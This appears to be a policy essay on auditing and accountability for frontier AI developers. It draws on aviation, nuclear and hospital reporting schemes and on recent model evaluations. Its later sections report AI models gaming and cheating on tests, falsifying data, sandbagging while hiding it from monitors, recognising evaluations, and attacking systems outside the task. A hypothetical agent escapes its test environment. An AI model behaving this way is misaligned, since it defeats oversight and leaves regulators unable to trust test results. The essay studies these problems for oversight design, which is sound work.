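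Townhall would prefer to rely on liability because damages rise with the harm a product causes, but a company can't pay more than it has. A start-up with assets of $20 million loses roughly the same amount whether its model causes $20 million of damage or $2 billion. Compulsory insurance would reduce this problem, and the Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes it as an alternative to auditors whom developers choose. Insurers would have their own capital at stake when they assessed a developer's risks. However, compulsory insurance is still a mandate, and it would also cost small developers money.

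### The special position of open models

Townhall says that Meta is the competitor most exposed to an approval process, because it publishes models that anyone can run. Audit costs can't explain this exposure, since by the article's own figures Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year, while Anthropic and OpenAI have never had a profitable year.

A mandatory standard is hard to write for open models because many safeguards, such as monitoring requests and banning customers, work only while the developer keeps the weights private. An open model will fail any standard that assumes these controls, however much its developer spends. But if the regulator exempts open models, a company can avoid the standard by publishing its weights.

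Regulators could instead judge an open model by what it can do after someone removes its safeguards. Models with modest abilities would pass, and their developers would need to show little else. A highly capable model might fail, and its developer's only remedy would be to keep the weights private. This would treat the danger consistently, but it would also favour companies that sell access to closed models. The critics are therefore right that a neutral-looking rule can have uneven effects. In Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, said that "no one knows how to deal with" open models.

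### When checking becomes a ritual

Critics from both camps also worry that passing an audit will give false reassurance. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, developed the best-known version of this argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). In the 1980s and 1990s, Britain extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much of the public sector. Power argued that auditors often couldn't examine the work itself, so they examined the organisation's controls over it. Organisations then built control systems that were easy to audit, with many policies, committees and signed forms.

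Power thought that in some organisations this paperwork had little to do with the real work and left it unchanged. In others, staff began to do whatever the auditors counted. Either way, the organisation obtained a certificate. When a scandal showed that the certificate meant little, the usual response was to demand more auditing, so failure rarely discredited the practice.

Power wrote about Britain long before frontier AI, but some of his description fits the new laws fairly well. The Illinois auditor, for example, has a clearer right to read documents than to interview staff or test a model. The worry that companies will promise less if the state punishes broken promises also applies to New York's law, according to *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*.

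An audit can also cause harm by giving false assurance. A hospital might connect Heron to its patient records because the developer "passed its audit", when the auditor had looked only at how the company protects the model's weights. Without the audit, the hospital might have run its own checks. Unreliable tests make this worse, since even a diligent auditor may rely on results that mean less than they seem to.

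This shows only that some audits are useless and that a certificate doesn't reveal which. A writer in Accounting Today, who has drafted a model statute on the subject, suggests asking whether someone made a record at the time, whether anyone checked it against something specific, and whether an independent party can confirm the answer. These are good questions, but a determined bureaucracy could answer yes to all three and still treat the audit as a formality.

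For example, Heron's framework includes a promise that staff will investigate within 24 hours any alert about an AI agent acting outside its instructions. An auditor reads the policy, confirms that the responsible committee met every month, and checks that the chair signed the minutes. The auditor is independent, the 24-hour limit is specific, and the records were made at the time, but she has learned only that the committee meets, not whether staff investigate alerts within 24 hours.

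Another auditor arranges with the head of security to plant 20 false alerts over a month, without telling the staff who handle them. The staff investigate 13 on time and four late, and miss three. She has measured what the policy is supposed to produce, using a method that could have embarrassed the company. A fair test of any audit scheme is whether its auditors use methods like hers and whether a developer that is doing badly would probably get a bad report.

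Someone must then act on the three missed alerts. Bogen told The Deep View, a technology newsletter, that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". These might include a deadline for repairs, a repeat test, or a fine if the repeat test shows no improvement. The FRONTIER Act partly meets this need by setting a deadline for the developer's response.

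The other sign of a useful audit is that developers with clean reports have few serious incidents in the years that follow. A clean report alone isn't enough, because an auditor who never looked for problems could also issue one. If developers receive clean reports while their agents keep escaping from test environments, the auditors are probably checking the wrong things. A scheme should require someone to review the last audit after each serious incident and find out why it gave no warning. The first Illinois audits aren't due until 2028, so nobody can yet compare their results with later incidents.

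### Which harms to cover

Many people who want stricter AI rules object that the frontier laws cover the wrong harms, or too few. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the California, New York and Illinois laws all focus narrowly on the most severe potential harms. The FRONTIER Act is a little broader. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the theft of a model's weights would be a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, unlike in California. But it would not be a critical safety incident if a model rejected thousands of qualified job applicants because of their race.

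CDT's paper observes that the industry's proposals also mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. In July 2026 The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), a coalition of more than 240 organisations, asked a commission of House Democrats to support compulsory bias testing, privacy protections and "disparate impact" liability, under which a company can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a group even if it didn't intend to. Such a mandate could be extensive. IAPP's *A view from DC* counted at least six types of compulsory assessment in the draft AI Civil Rights Act proposed by Senators Ed Markey and Mazie Hirono. Many were outside audits that companies would have to send to the Federal Trade Commission within 30 days.

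Defenders of the narrow laws reply that other laws deal with everyday harms. They are partly right. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that 14 states under full Democratic or Republican control passed laws on companion chatbots or similar services this year. The reply is much weaker on discrimination. Colorado passed the first general state law on AI in 2024, but MacCleery (2026), in *America’s AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, laments that legislators removed its ban on algorithmic discrimination, its duty of care and its impact assessments. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) confirms that a narrower law on consequential automated decisions has replaced it.

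A more persuasive reply is that discrimination calls for a different kind of audit. An employer might use Heron to screen 500 similarly qualified applicants from each of two groups. If Heron recommends 30% of one group and 18% of the other, an auditor can find that gap in the employer's records. She might find no gap at another company that gives Heron different instructions, so she would have learned little about either employer by examining Heron before release. The frontier thresholds are also useless here, since a small, cheap model can discriminate as badly as a large one.

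The civil rights groups can answer that some of the bias may come from Heron, in which case it would affect hiring at thousands of employers. A tester could send Heron pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and the developer could then correct the problem for every employer at once. This test is inexpensive, and its results are easier to interpret than the results of most tests for catastrophic risk, because the harm happens often enough to be counted. It would make sense to require this test of developers and leave the fuller audit to the companies that use the model.

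Part of the dispute is about what Congress might give up in exchange for mandatory audits. In March the White House urged Congress to override state AI laws and to create no new regulator, while the Leadership Conference wants any federal law to leave state laws in place. If Congress required audits for catastrophic risk but overrode state protections against discrimination, many people would be worse off. The FRONTIER Act would override state law only on frontier safety and catastrophic risk, so it doesn't propose that trade.

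Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that laws for a few frontier companies "may be necessary today", but consider them far too limited for the market's wider problems. They want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce safety testing and also protect competition and personal data. Such an agency could address harms left uncovered by gaps between separate laws. It would need biologists, security specialists, economists and civil rights lawyers to do all its work well, and Congress would have to decide which to hire first.

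## Whether one regime can both hold developers to account and help them learn

Auditors need developers to record safety failures honestly and to fix them. A law that punishes these failures gives developers a reason to prevent them, but also to hide them. Developers will probably report more failures under a scheme that promises not to punish anyone, but they may then report a problem without fixing it.

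Hidden failures make learning harder because people often need several reports to notice a pattern. Suppose Heron's developer has 40 minor safety lapses a year, and one badly designed tool causes five of them. A reviewer will suspect the tool only if she sees at least two of the five. She has about an 8% chance of seeing that many if staff report one lapse in ten, and about a 91% chance if they report six in ten. But the developer still has to replace the tool, and even a full set of reports doesn't oblige it to.

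### Three purposes, one audit

In *Does Public Accountability Work?*, Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart (2008) define accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to a "forum". The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the person may face consequences. They distinguish three purposes of accountability: letting citizens and their representatives control those who act for them (democratic), preventing and uncovering abuses of power (constitutional), and making organisations better at their work (learning).

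Suppose an auditor finds that Heron's developer switched off the monitoring of its internal AI agents for nine days to finish a training run. The company's framework forbids this, but the head of research approved it. The auditor reports the full details to the board and the regulator, but the public version mentions only "a temporary departure from monitoring procedures". Nobody pays a fine. The developer installs a lock that two people must open, discusses the lapse with its staff, and lets the auditor test the lock a month later.

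| Purpose | What it asks | Verdict on this audit |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | Do elected representatives know what happened, and can they change the developer's behaviour? | Poor, because a legislator who reads the public version can't tell that a senior manager knowingly broke a rule |
| Constitutional | Can the forum investigate properly, and can it punish misconduct? | Mixed, because the auditor found the breach but the manager and the company paid nothing for it |
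| Learning | Does the developer get an accurate and timely diagnosis, and does it act on it? | Good, because the developer changed its system and the auditor checked the change |

The three tests come from work on government bodies. A private developer doesn't exercise delegated public power, so the democratic test applies more naturally to the regulator, which answers to the legislature for how it supervises the developer. The other two tests need little adjustment.

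Bovens and colleagues see a particular conflict between the constitutional and learning purposes. A forum needs strong powers to prevent abuse, but people learn more readily when they feel safe enough to re-examine their own work. They decline to rank the purposes and recommend judging each arrangement by all three. They say a forum that supports learning must be strong enough that people prepare for its questions and safe enough that they don't become defensive.

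Their field study of eight supervisory boards at Dutch government agencies shows how hard that balance is. The boards typically met every two months, saw major plans before the minister did, and asked difficult questions. Managers valued the advice and took it seriously, partly because the boards had formal powers and links to the ministry. But the boards preferred giving informal advice to using those powers, and they usually sided with management in conflicts with the minister. Assessors whom a regulator places inside an AI company could also come to prefer informal advice and side with the company.

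Adding more forums doesn't solve this, because it can lead to what Bovens and colleagues call "accountability overload", in which the demands take too much time, contradict one another, set unrealistic standards or encourage people to game them. Having to report the same incident to California and New York by different deadlines doesn't by itself overload a developer. But if each state also wanted its own definitions, interviews and follow-up plan, the safety staff might spend the week after an incident filling in forms.

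### What the experiments found

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed psychological research on how people think when they know they must answer to someone. They found that accountability can reduce bias, increase it or have no effect on it. People are most likely to question their own reasoning if they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask.

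Philip Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment, and that people also need to respect the audience and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested an explanation experimentally. People tend to agree with an audience whose views they know. If they don't know the audience's views, they look for objections in advance, and if they have already committed themselves, they look for reasons why they were right.

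An auditor who arrives after Heron's launch is therefore likely to hear the developer's managers defend it. She would do better to tell them, while they are still undecided about launching, that she will ask how they weighed the evidence. However, fairness requires a published standard, and managers can learn from it what she wants to hear. A partial solution is to publish the standard but keep secret which decisions she will examine.

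Professionals also adapt to their audience. In the study *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

Much of the research compares *process accountability*, where people answer for how they reached a decision, with *outcome accountability*, where they answer for how it turned out. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) found that laboratory studies mostly favoured process accountability. People who had to explain their method searched for information more thoroughly, gave better-calibrated probabilities, and were less inclined to keep investing in a failing project. One explanation is that they felt safe as long as they could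 defend their procedure.

Patil and colleagues doubt that these results carry over to real organisations. The experimenters usually didn't say what a good process was, so participants had to think hard about it, whereas employees with a manual can simply follow it. Participants in the process groups were also often promised an interview, while those in the outcome groups might get only a score or a bonus, so the benefit may have come partly from respectful treatment. Asking people to "help us to understand" a decision can also have a different effect from asking them to "justify" it. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reported that the advantage of process accountability appeared in relatively simple tasks and did not extend to more complex ones.

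In the largest test, which lasted ten months, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*) recruited 1,850 people to forecast political events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They trained all the forecasters in the main experiment and randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, the quality of their reasoning, or both equally. They then averaged each group's forecasts and calculated the Brier score, an error measure that runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible).

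Outcome accountability gave the best score, 0.28, followed by 0.30 for the combination and 0.33 for process accountability. The gap between outcome and process accountability grew over time. But process accountability produced explanations that did more to improve other people's forecasts. The combination was more accurate than process accountability alone, and better for sharing knowledge than outcome accountability alone. A separate group with no accountability scored much worse, at 0.41, although the researchers hadn't assigned people to it at random.

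The result mostly supports using both forms for AI, with a large reservation. The forecasters learned the answers to about three of their questions each month, but a developer that worries about a biological attack may never learn whether its safeguards prevented one, so nobody can hold it to that outcome in time to help. A regulator can still judge the developer on frequent and clear outcomes, such as how many planted alerts the developer's staff investigate or how well it predicts the results of an outside test. For the rarest dangers, the regulator will mostly have to judge the developer's reasoning.

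Companies can game both outcome targets and process rules. Tetlock and Mellers recall in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* that the food company Heinz paid managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying early for services, at a cost to the company. Process rules can turn into paperwork that impresses outsiders.

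Tetlock and Mellers also explain why more pressure may not improve judgment. If two of Heron's testers are equally skilled, but one expects to lose her job if she clears a dangerous model, she will fail more models, both dangerous and safe, without being any better at telling them apart. A society that fears catastrophe may want that shift, but it needs better tests to improve the judgment itself.

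### Why better hospital units reported more errors

Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, expected well-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* describes her study of eight units in two hospitals, published in 1996. For six months, medical investigators looked for errors by reading charts daily, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. Nurses, doctors and pharmacists rated their units in a survey, which 159 of 289 people returned. Another researcher, who hadn't seen the survey or the error figures, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes.

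The units with better ratings had more detected errors. The error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days and correlated at 0.74 with ratings of the nurse manager's coaching. The observer's ranking of the units by openness closely matched their error rates, except for one unit.

Edmondson concluded that staff in the open units were probably more willing to report. The data support this. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 with errors that investigators also found in the charts, which is too weak to be statistically significant with eight units. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said that her manager made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes another interview from the study, in which a nurse said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad".

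Edmondson studied only eight units and acknowledged that she couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors anyone detected, so she did not show that open units are safer. Later research hasn't settled the question. *Psychological safety and patient safety*, a systematic review, found a significant link between the two in only five of nine studies. (Psychological safety is the belief that one can speak up without humiliation or punishment.) Some of those five were hard to interpret. In one, psychiatric units with less psychological safety restrained patients more often, but units with more of it isolated patients more often.

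Staff also seem to report more if they see that someone uses the reports. In a survey study summarised by AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety site run by a US health agency, feedback about errors and organisational learning had the strongest association with frequent reporting. The study measured what people believed about reporting at their hospital, so it doesn't prove that feedback causes more reports.

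The most direct lesson for AI regulators is not to rank developers by how many incidents they report. When California publishes its first annual summary, a high total could mean that the models are dangerous, that the companies report incidents honestly, or both.

A better measure, modeled on the comparison between voluntary reports and charts, would be the share of lapses that a developer's staff report. An auditor could estimate it by searching a random sample of the developer's logs for lapses and checking how many staff had already reported. If she finds 20 at Heron's developer and staff had reported 15 of them, the developer catches and admits most of its problems. If she finds eight at a rival and staff had reported one, the rival has fewer lapses but reports a smaller share of them.

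### Reporting and investigation in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made almost the same mistake and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took it over as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may call the reporter for details. They then remove the names, return the identifying part of the form to the reporter, and warn airlines and the FAA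 about hazards.

The reporter also gets limited protection. The FAA can still record the violation if it learns of it from another source, but it normally waives the fine or suspension if she filed her report within ten days, her mistake was inadvertent, and the FAA had not found her in violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence, and NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with names attached.

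These limits address much of the worry that confidentiality excuses misconduct. A pilot who crashes a plane can't avoid punishment by filing a report, and no pilot can use the waiver every year. But because reporting is voluntary, NASA can't tell from the reports how common a mistake is or whether it is becoming rarer.

In aviation, by contrast, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets this standard in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international air travel. Under Annex 13, countries should keep any court case separate from the investigation. They should also protect witness statements and cockpit recordings, unless an authority decides that the reasons for disclosure outweigh the harm to future investigations.

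The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't fine an airline or ground a plane. It makes recommendations, and the Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to those addressed to it. People who sue for damages can't use the board's report as evidence, although they can use much of the factual material.

Separating safety investigations from prosecutions doesn't give anyone immunity. After a Concorde crashed near Paris in 2000, French investigators published their findings, and French prosecutors separately brought a criminal case. A court convicted Continental Airlines and one of its mechanics in 2010, and an appeal court overturned the convictions two years later. Witnesses who know that a prosecution may follow could still choose their words carefully, a problem that Annex 13 reduces but can't remove.

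### Peer review in nuclear power

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years. They watch the operators at work, compare them with the best in the industry, and give the plant a rating.

INPO keeps the reports from the public, so reviewers can be blunt. It shows the ratings to the chief executives of the other companies, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has its own inspectors at every plant and can fine or close a plant. NRC staff may also read INPO's reports at the plants.

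In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees recounts how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then told the parent company's directors that its senior managers were to blame, and the top executives left. INPO had understood the problem early, but the company changed its leadership only after the regulator closed the plant.

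### What frontier AI lacks

The aviation and nuclear schemes depend on conditions that frontier AI only partly meets. Many airlines fly the same aircraft by similar procedures, so a warning from one is often useful to the others. Five major American companies build frontier models, and each uses its own software. With so few companies, even an anonymous report that a coding agent with a new kind of memory had disabled its monitor could easily identify the company, and perhaps the team.

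Peer review is harder for the same reason. A nuclear engineer could inspect another company's reactor without learning much that would help her employer win customers, and many American power companies had local monopolies when INPO began. A researcher from OpenAI who inspected Anthropic would see her rival's most valuable secrets. Independent auditors can partly replace peers. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) notes that outside auditors see several developers' work, while each developer usually sees only its own. Auditors could pass general lessons between companies without revealing the technical details behind them.

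Nuclear companies also knew that one bad accident could turn the public against all of them. AI companies face some of that danger, but they can also gain customers from a rival's scandal. No AI regulator has inspectors permanently at each developer. Apollo Research says auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them to improve safety, and INPO found the same at Peach Bottom.

Protection from the regulator is worth less to an AI engineer than to a pilot, whose licence the FAA can suspend. An engineer needs no licence and is more likely to fear her manager, the loss of her company shares, or a lawsuit over confidential information. A reporting law for AI would therefore have to protect engineers from their employers.

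SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only some of the reports that a learning scheme needs. Most of those reports concern small, quickly repaired lapses, which may be neither catastrophic dangers nor breaches of the Act.

Frontier AI has one advantage over aviation, which is that small failures are common and computers can record much of what an agent does. An investigator who studies a pilot's mistake may depend on the pilot's memory. Developers could collect thousands of cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions without doing harm. But nobody yet knows which of these cases are early signs of a disaster and which are trivial, whereas aviation investigators have learned from decades of accidents which small mistakes can lead to disaster.

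### The record of voluntary government testing

The nearest AI equivalent is the testing that CAISI and UK AISI do by agreement with developers. Both bodies get early access and can't punish anyone, so a developer has little reason to fear an honest result.

In September 2025 OpenAI described some of the findings by CAISI and UK AISI. CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but CAISI combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let someone control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports about safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led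 to changes.

Anthropic published a similar account that month. Government testers had found ways past the filters that block dangerous requests, and one discovery led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of blocking only that one attack.

These are good results, judged by whether the developers learned. The testers found problems that the developers had missed or dismissed and explained them privately, and the developers made quick fixes. But the details come mainly from the developers, who chose which successes to describe. They didn't publish a full list of findings, so outsiders can't tell what proportion they fixed.

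In late 2024, the two institutes published longer reports on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. The American testers got past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most of their attempts, using methods that were already public. Anthropic had released the model about a month before that report. The release may have been reasonable, since the model's abilities were limited, but the testers couldn't require Anthropic to fix the safeguards.

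The public has seen few of CAISI's evaluations, so legislators can't tell which problems recur, which developers cooperate, or whether any developer released a model against the testers' advice. The arrangement does badly on the democratic test and worse on the constitutional one.

The suspension of Fable 5 may also have made the arrangement less useful for learning, because the government had published no rule for when news of a jailbreak would lead to punishment. The lack of a rule and CAISI's informal link to the White House now give developers reason to wonder who else will hear what they tell the testers, although there is no public evidence that they have begun to withhold information.

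### One escape, three ways to report it

During a hacking test, a copy of Heron gets out of its test environment through a badly configured connection and reaches a university's server. The contact lasts 40 minutes and does no known damage. An engineer notices the next morning and closes the connection. Her team is behind schedule, so she doesn't tell anyone. Three months later, an auditor compares the network logs with the list of incidents and finds that this one is missing.

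In a punitive system, every report goes to an enforcement office, and the auditor's finding leads to a $1 million fine. The fine gives managers at every developer a reason to look for unreported escapes, but also a reason to send each suspected escape to their lawyers, who will ask whether it meets the legal definition and advise staff to write less down. The engineer is an obvious person to dismiss, even though she closed the connection promptly. If she is dismissed, her former colleagues may conclude that it would have been safer not to look at the logs.

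With a confidential channel, the engineer could have reported the escape on the morning she found it. Analysts at an independent body would have called her and discovered that the testing software leaves the connection open by default. They would have warned every developer without naming her or her company, and two rivals would have found the same fault. But if the analysts had already warned Heron's developer twice about the connection, they could only have written again. The university might also never have learned that an AI model had entered its server.

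A two-channel design separates reporting the incident from explaining it. The company must quickly tell the regulator the basic facts, including what happened, which outside systems the model reached, and whether the danger is over. It must also warn the university. The engineer gives her full account to the independent body. That body can't use the account to discipline her, and her employer must not punish her for giving it.

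The regulator fines the company for silence, false statements or failing to make repairs, but not for an honest mistake that it reports promptly. In this case the engineer kept the escape to herself, so the regulator would need to ask whether managers knew about it or had made it hard for her to speak up. The regulator could still use the network logs, which it has the power to demand anyway. Otherwise a company could protect damaging records by attaching them to a confidential report.

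The rules for moving information from the confidential body to the regulator need to be public before anyone files a report.

| What the confidential body learns | What it tells the regulator |
|---|---|
| People outside the company are still in danger | The danger and what the regulator needs to stop it, immediately |
| Someone deliberately hid the escape, falsified a record or committed a crime | The evidence, with names |
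| The company missed the agreed date for a repair | The fault and the missed date, without the reporter's name |
| The same fault caused another escape after a warning | Both incidents and the warning, without the reporter's name |
| An honest mistake that the company has repaired | Only an anonymous technical summary |

Someone outside the enforcement office should decide whether a case meets these conditions and give written reasons. If the threshold is too low, engineers will treat the confidential channel as another route to the prosecutor, and if it is too high, problems can be reported there without anyone having to fix them. An annual count of the cases passed to enforcement would let legislators look for either failure without learning who reported the problems.

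Information should also move from the regulator to the confidential body. Enforcement staff may learn from a fine or an inspection how a model got out, and other developers need that technical lesson before the legal case ends. The regulator can release it without names once the developers at risk have had time to fix the vulnerability.

The same approach can protect outside researchers. Brundage and colleagues want "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing, so that people who find a flaw needn't fear being sued for looking. They would protect only auditors who follow established good practice, and would design the protection to avoid a gap in liability. A researcher who tests Heron's safeguards carefully and reports privately would be protected, but she would lose that protection if she copied customers' data or sold the attack. Her report wouldn't excuse Heron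 from repairing the flaw.

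## How far test results can support a release decision

A regulator has to decide what a developer's test results prove, even when the developer reports them honestly. Suppose testers spend a month trying to get the model Heron to help a novice make a pathogen, and it never gives useful help. The testers can truthfully write that they found no dangerous capability. The developer would like to tell the public that Heron has none, which is a much stronger claim.

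A test that finds an ability is easier to interpret than one that doesn't. In December 2026 UK AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, had broken into the institute's hardest practice network in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If the attempts were independent, we can be 95% confident that the model succeeds at least 78% of the time under those conditions. Twelve failures would have proved much less, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt, a new tool or a longer run. UK AISI said its results showed only the models' minimum capabilities, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes evaluations as a lower bound.

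### What must hold before a pass means safety

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the assumptions behind a reassuring test result. The testers must have considered all the relevant threats. Their tasks must be good substitutes for the real danger. They must also have drawn out the model's full ability, which they can't do if the model deliberately performs badly.

Testers can most easily look for threats that have already appeared. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, UK AISI tested it with simulations based on real incidents in which models had tried to plant malicious code in public software projects. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the institute warned that a full assessment would also have to find failures that no earlier model had shown, and that nobody yet knows how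 to do this. Barnett and Thiergart think testers may be able to justify their list of threats from human criminals, because specialists can work out what a criminal would try. But a model acting on its own might find a method that no person has thought of.

A substitute task is reassuring only if a model that fails it would also fail at the real task. Zero Energy, UK AISI's practice network, imitates the systems of a company that does sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network was easier to attack than a well-defended company because it had no security staff, some Windows protections were off, and a badly configured router let the models skip a stage of the attack. A senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore cautioned that the models' success doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any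 hardened organisation. But Zero Energy was also small and tidy, without the old, neglected equipment that makes many real companies easier to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every attempt on Zero Energy but might still break into a company with such equipment.

The third assumption, that testers have drawn out the model's full ability, can fail because the model refuses to answer. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge. The model scored 63%, well below OpenAI's expert baseline of 80%. But it had declined to fully answer many of the questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted all of those as correct. OpenAI took the cautious reading and kept its stronger biological safeguards, partly because of this test. An outside tester who counted refusals as wrong answers would have reported that Astra knew less than the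 experts.

Test results also depend on how much effort goes into the test. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. When OpenAI's own specialists gave the model up to 64 helper agents, it broke through the defences of an operating system and, in a total of 41 hours, those of a widely used browser. The targets were different, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a regulator who had read only Irregular's results could have underestimated what the model can do with more time and help.

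### One model, three scores

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes half the time. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The model kept cheating, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) found a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the time-horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

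| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given; the estimate is far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. If a law required extra safeguards for any model with an estimated time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual method but not under either of the other two.

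There are reasonable arguments for each method. A model that copies the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task. But finding a hidden answer also takes skill, and a model that breaks the rules to finish a job may be dangerous for that reason. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how much a model cheats, so some of the difference between models may come from the tester's instructions.

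METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, because the long-term trend and scores OpenAI shared from other tests suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The inference is sensible, but some of the evidence came from the developer, and a long-term trend poorly predicts the capabilities of a model that departs from it.

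### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It matters because a model that behaves safely only during tests can pass them and still behave unsafely after release. Researchers usually measure it by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI, the model stated in its reasoning that it was in a test in 41.1% of samples at one of its higher effort settings and 50.6% at the maximum setting. The earlier GPT-5.5 had a rate of 27.7%, compared with Astra's 41.1%. Astra also misbehaved far less than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo said Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment,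 given its awareness of being tested and the short testing period.

To make its own test more realistic, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work and had Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol redo the last step of each. Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

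That comparison is good evidence that Astra's improvement isn't just better behavior when it suspects a test. But it can only exclude cases in which the model writes that suspicion down. OpenAI found that Astra tends to write shorter reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and has more control over what it writes. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform and hide it, OpenAI's monitors often missed the deception. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would do this unprompted, but OpenAI concluded that its monitoring probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did.

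In June, METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because a company that notices and reports such misbehaviour would probably also notice worse. It said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra, released ten weeks later, had a better record, more awareness and reasoning that is harder to monitor. A well-behaved model would produce those results, but so might one that hides its misbehaviour well. METR thinks nobody can tell the two apart without deep access to the developer's internal systems, which traditional pre-release evaluations don't provide.

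Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. OpenAI reports that the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). After the institute made it clearer that the internet was off limits, the number fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%). Help Net Security, citing the institute's own account, reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. It is unclear why this figure for Astra is higher than OpenAI's.

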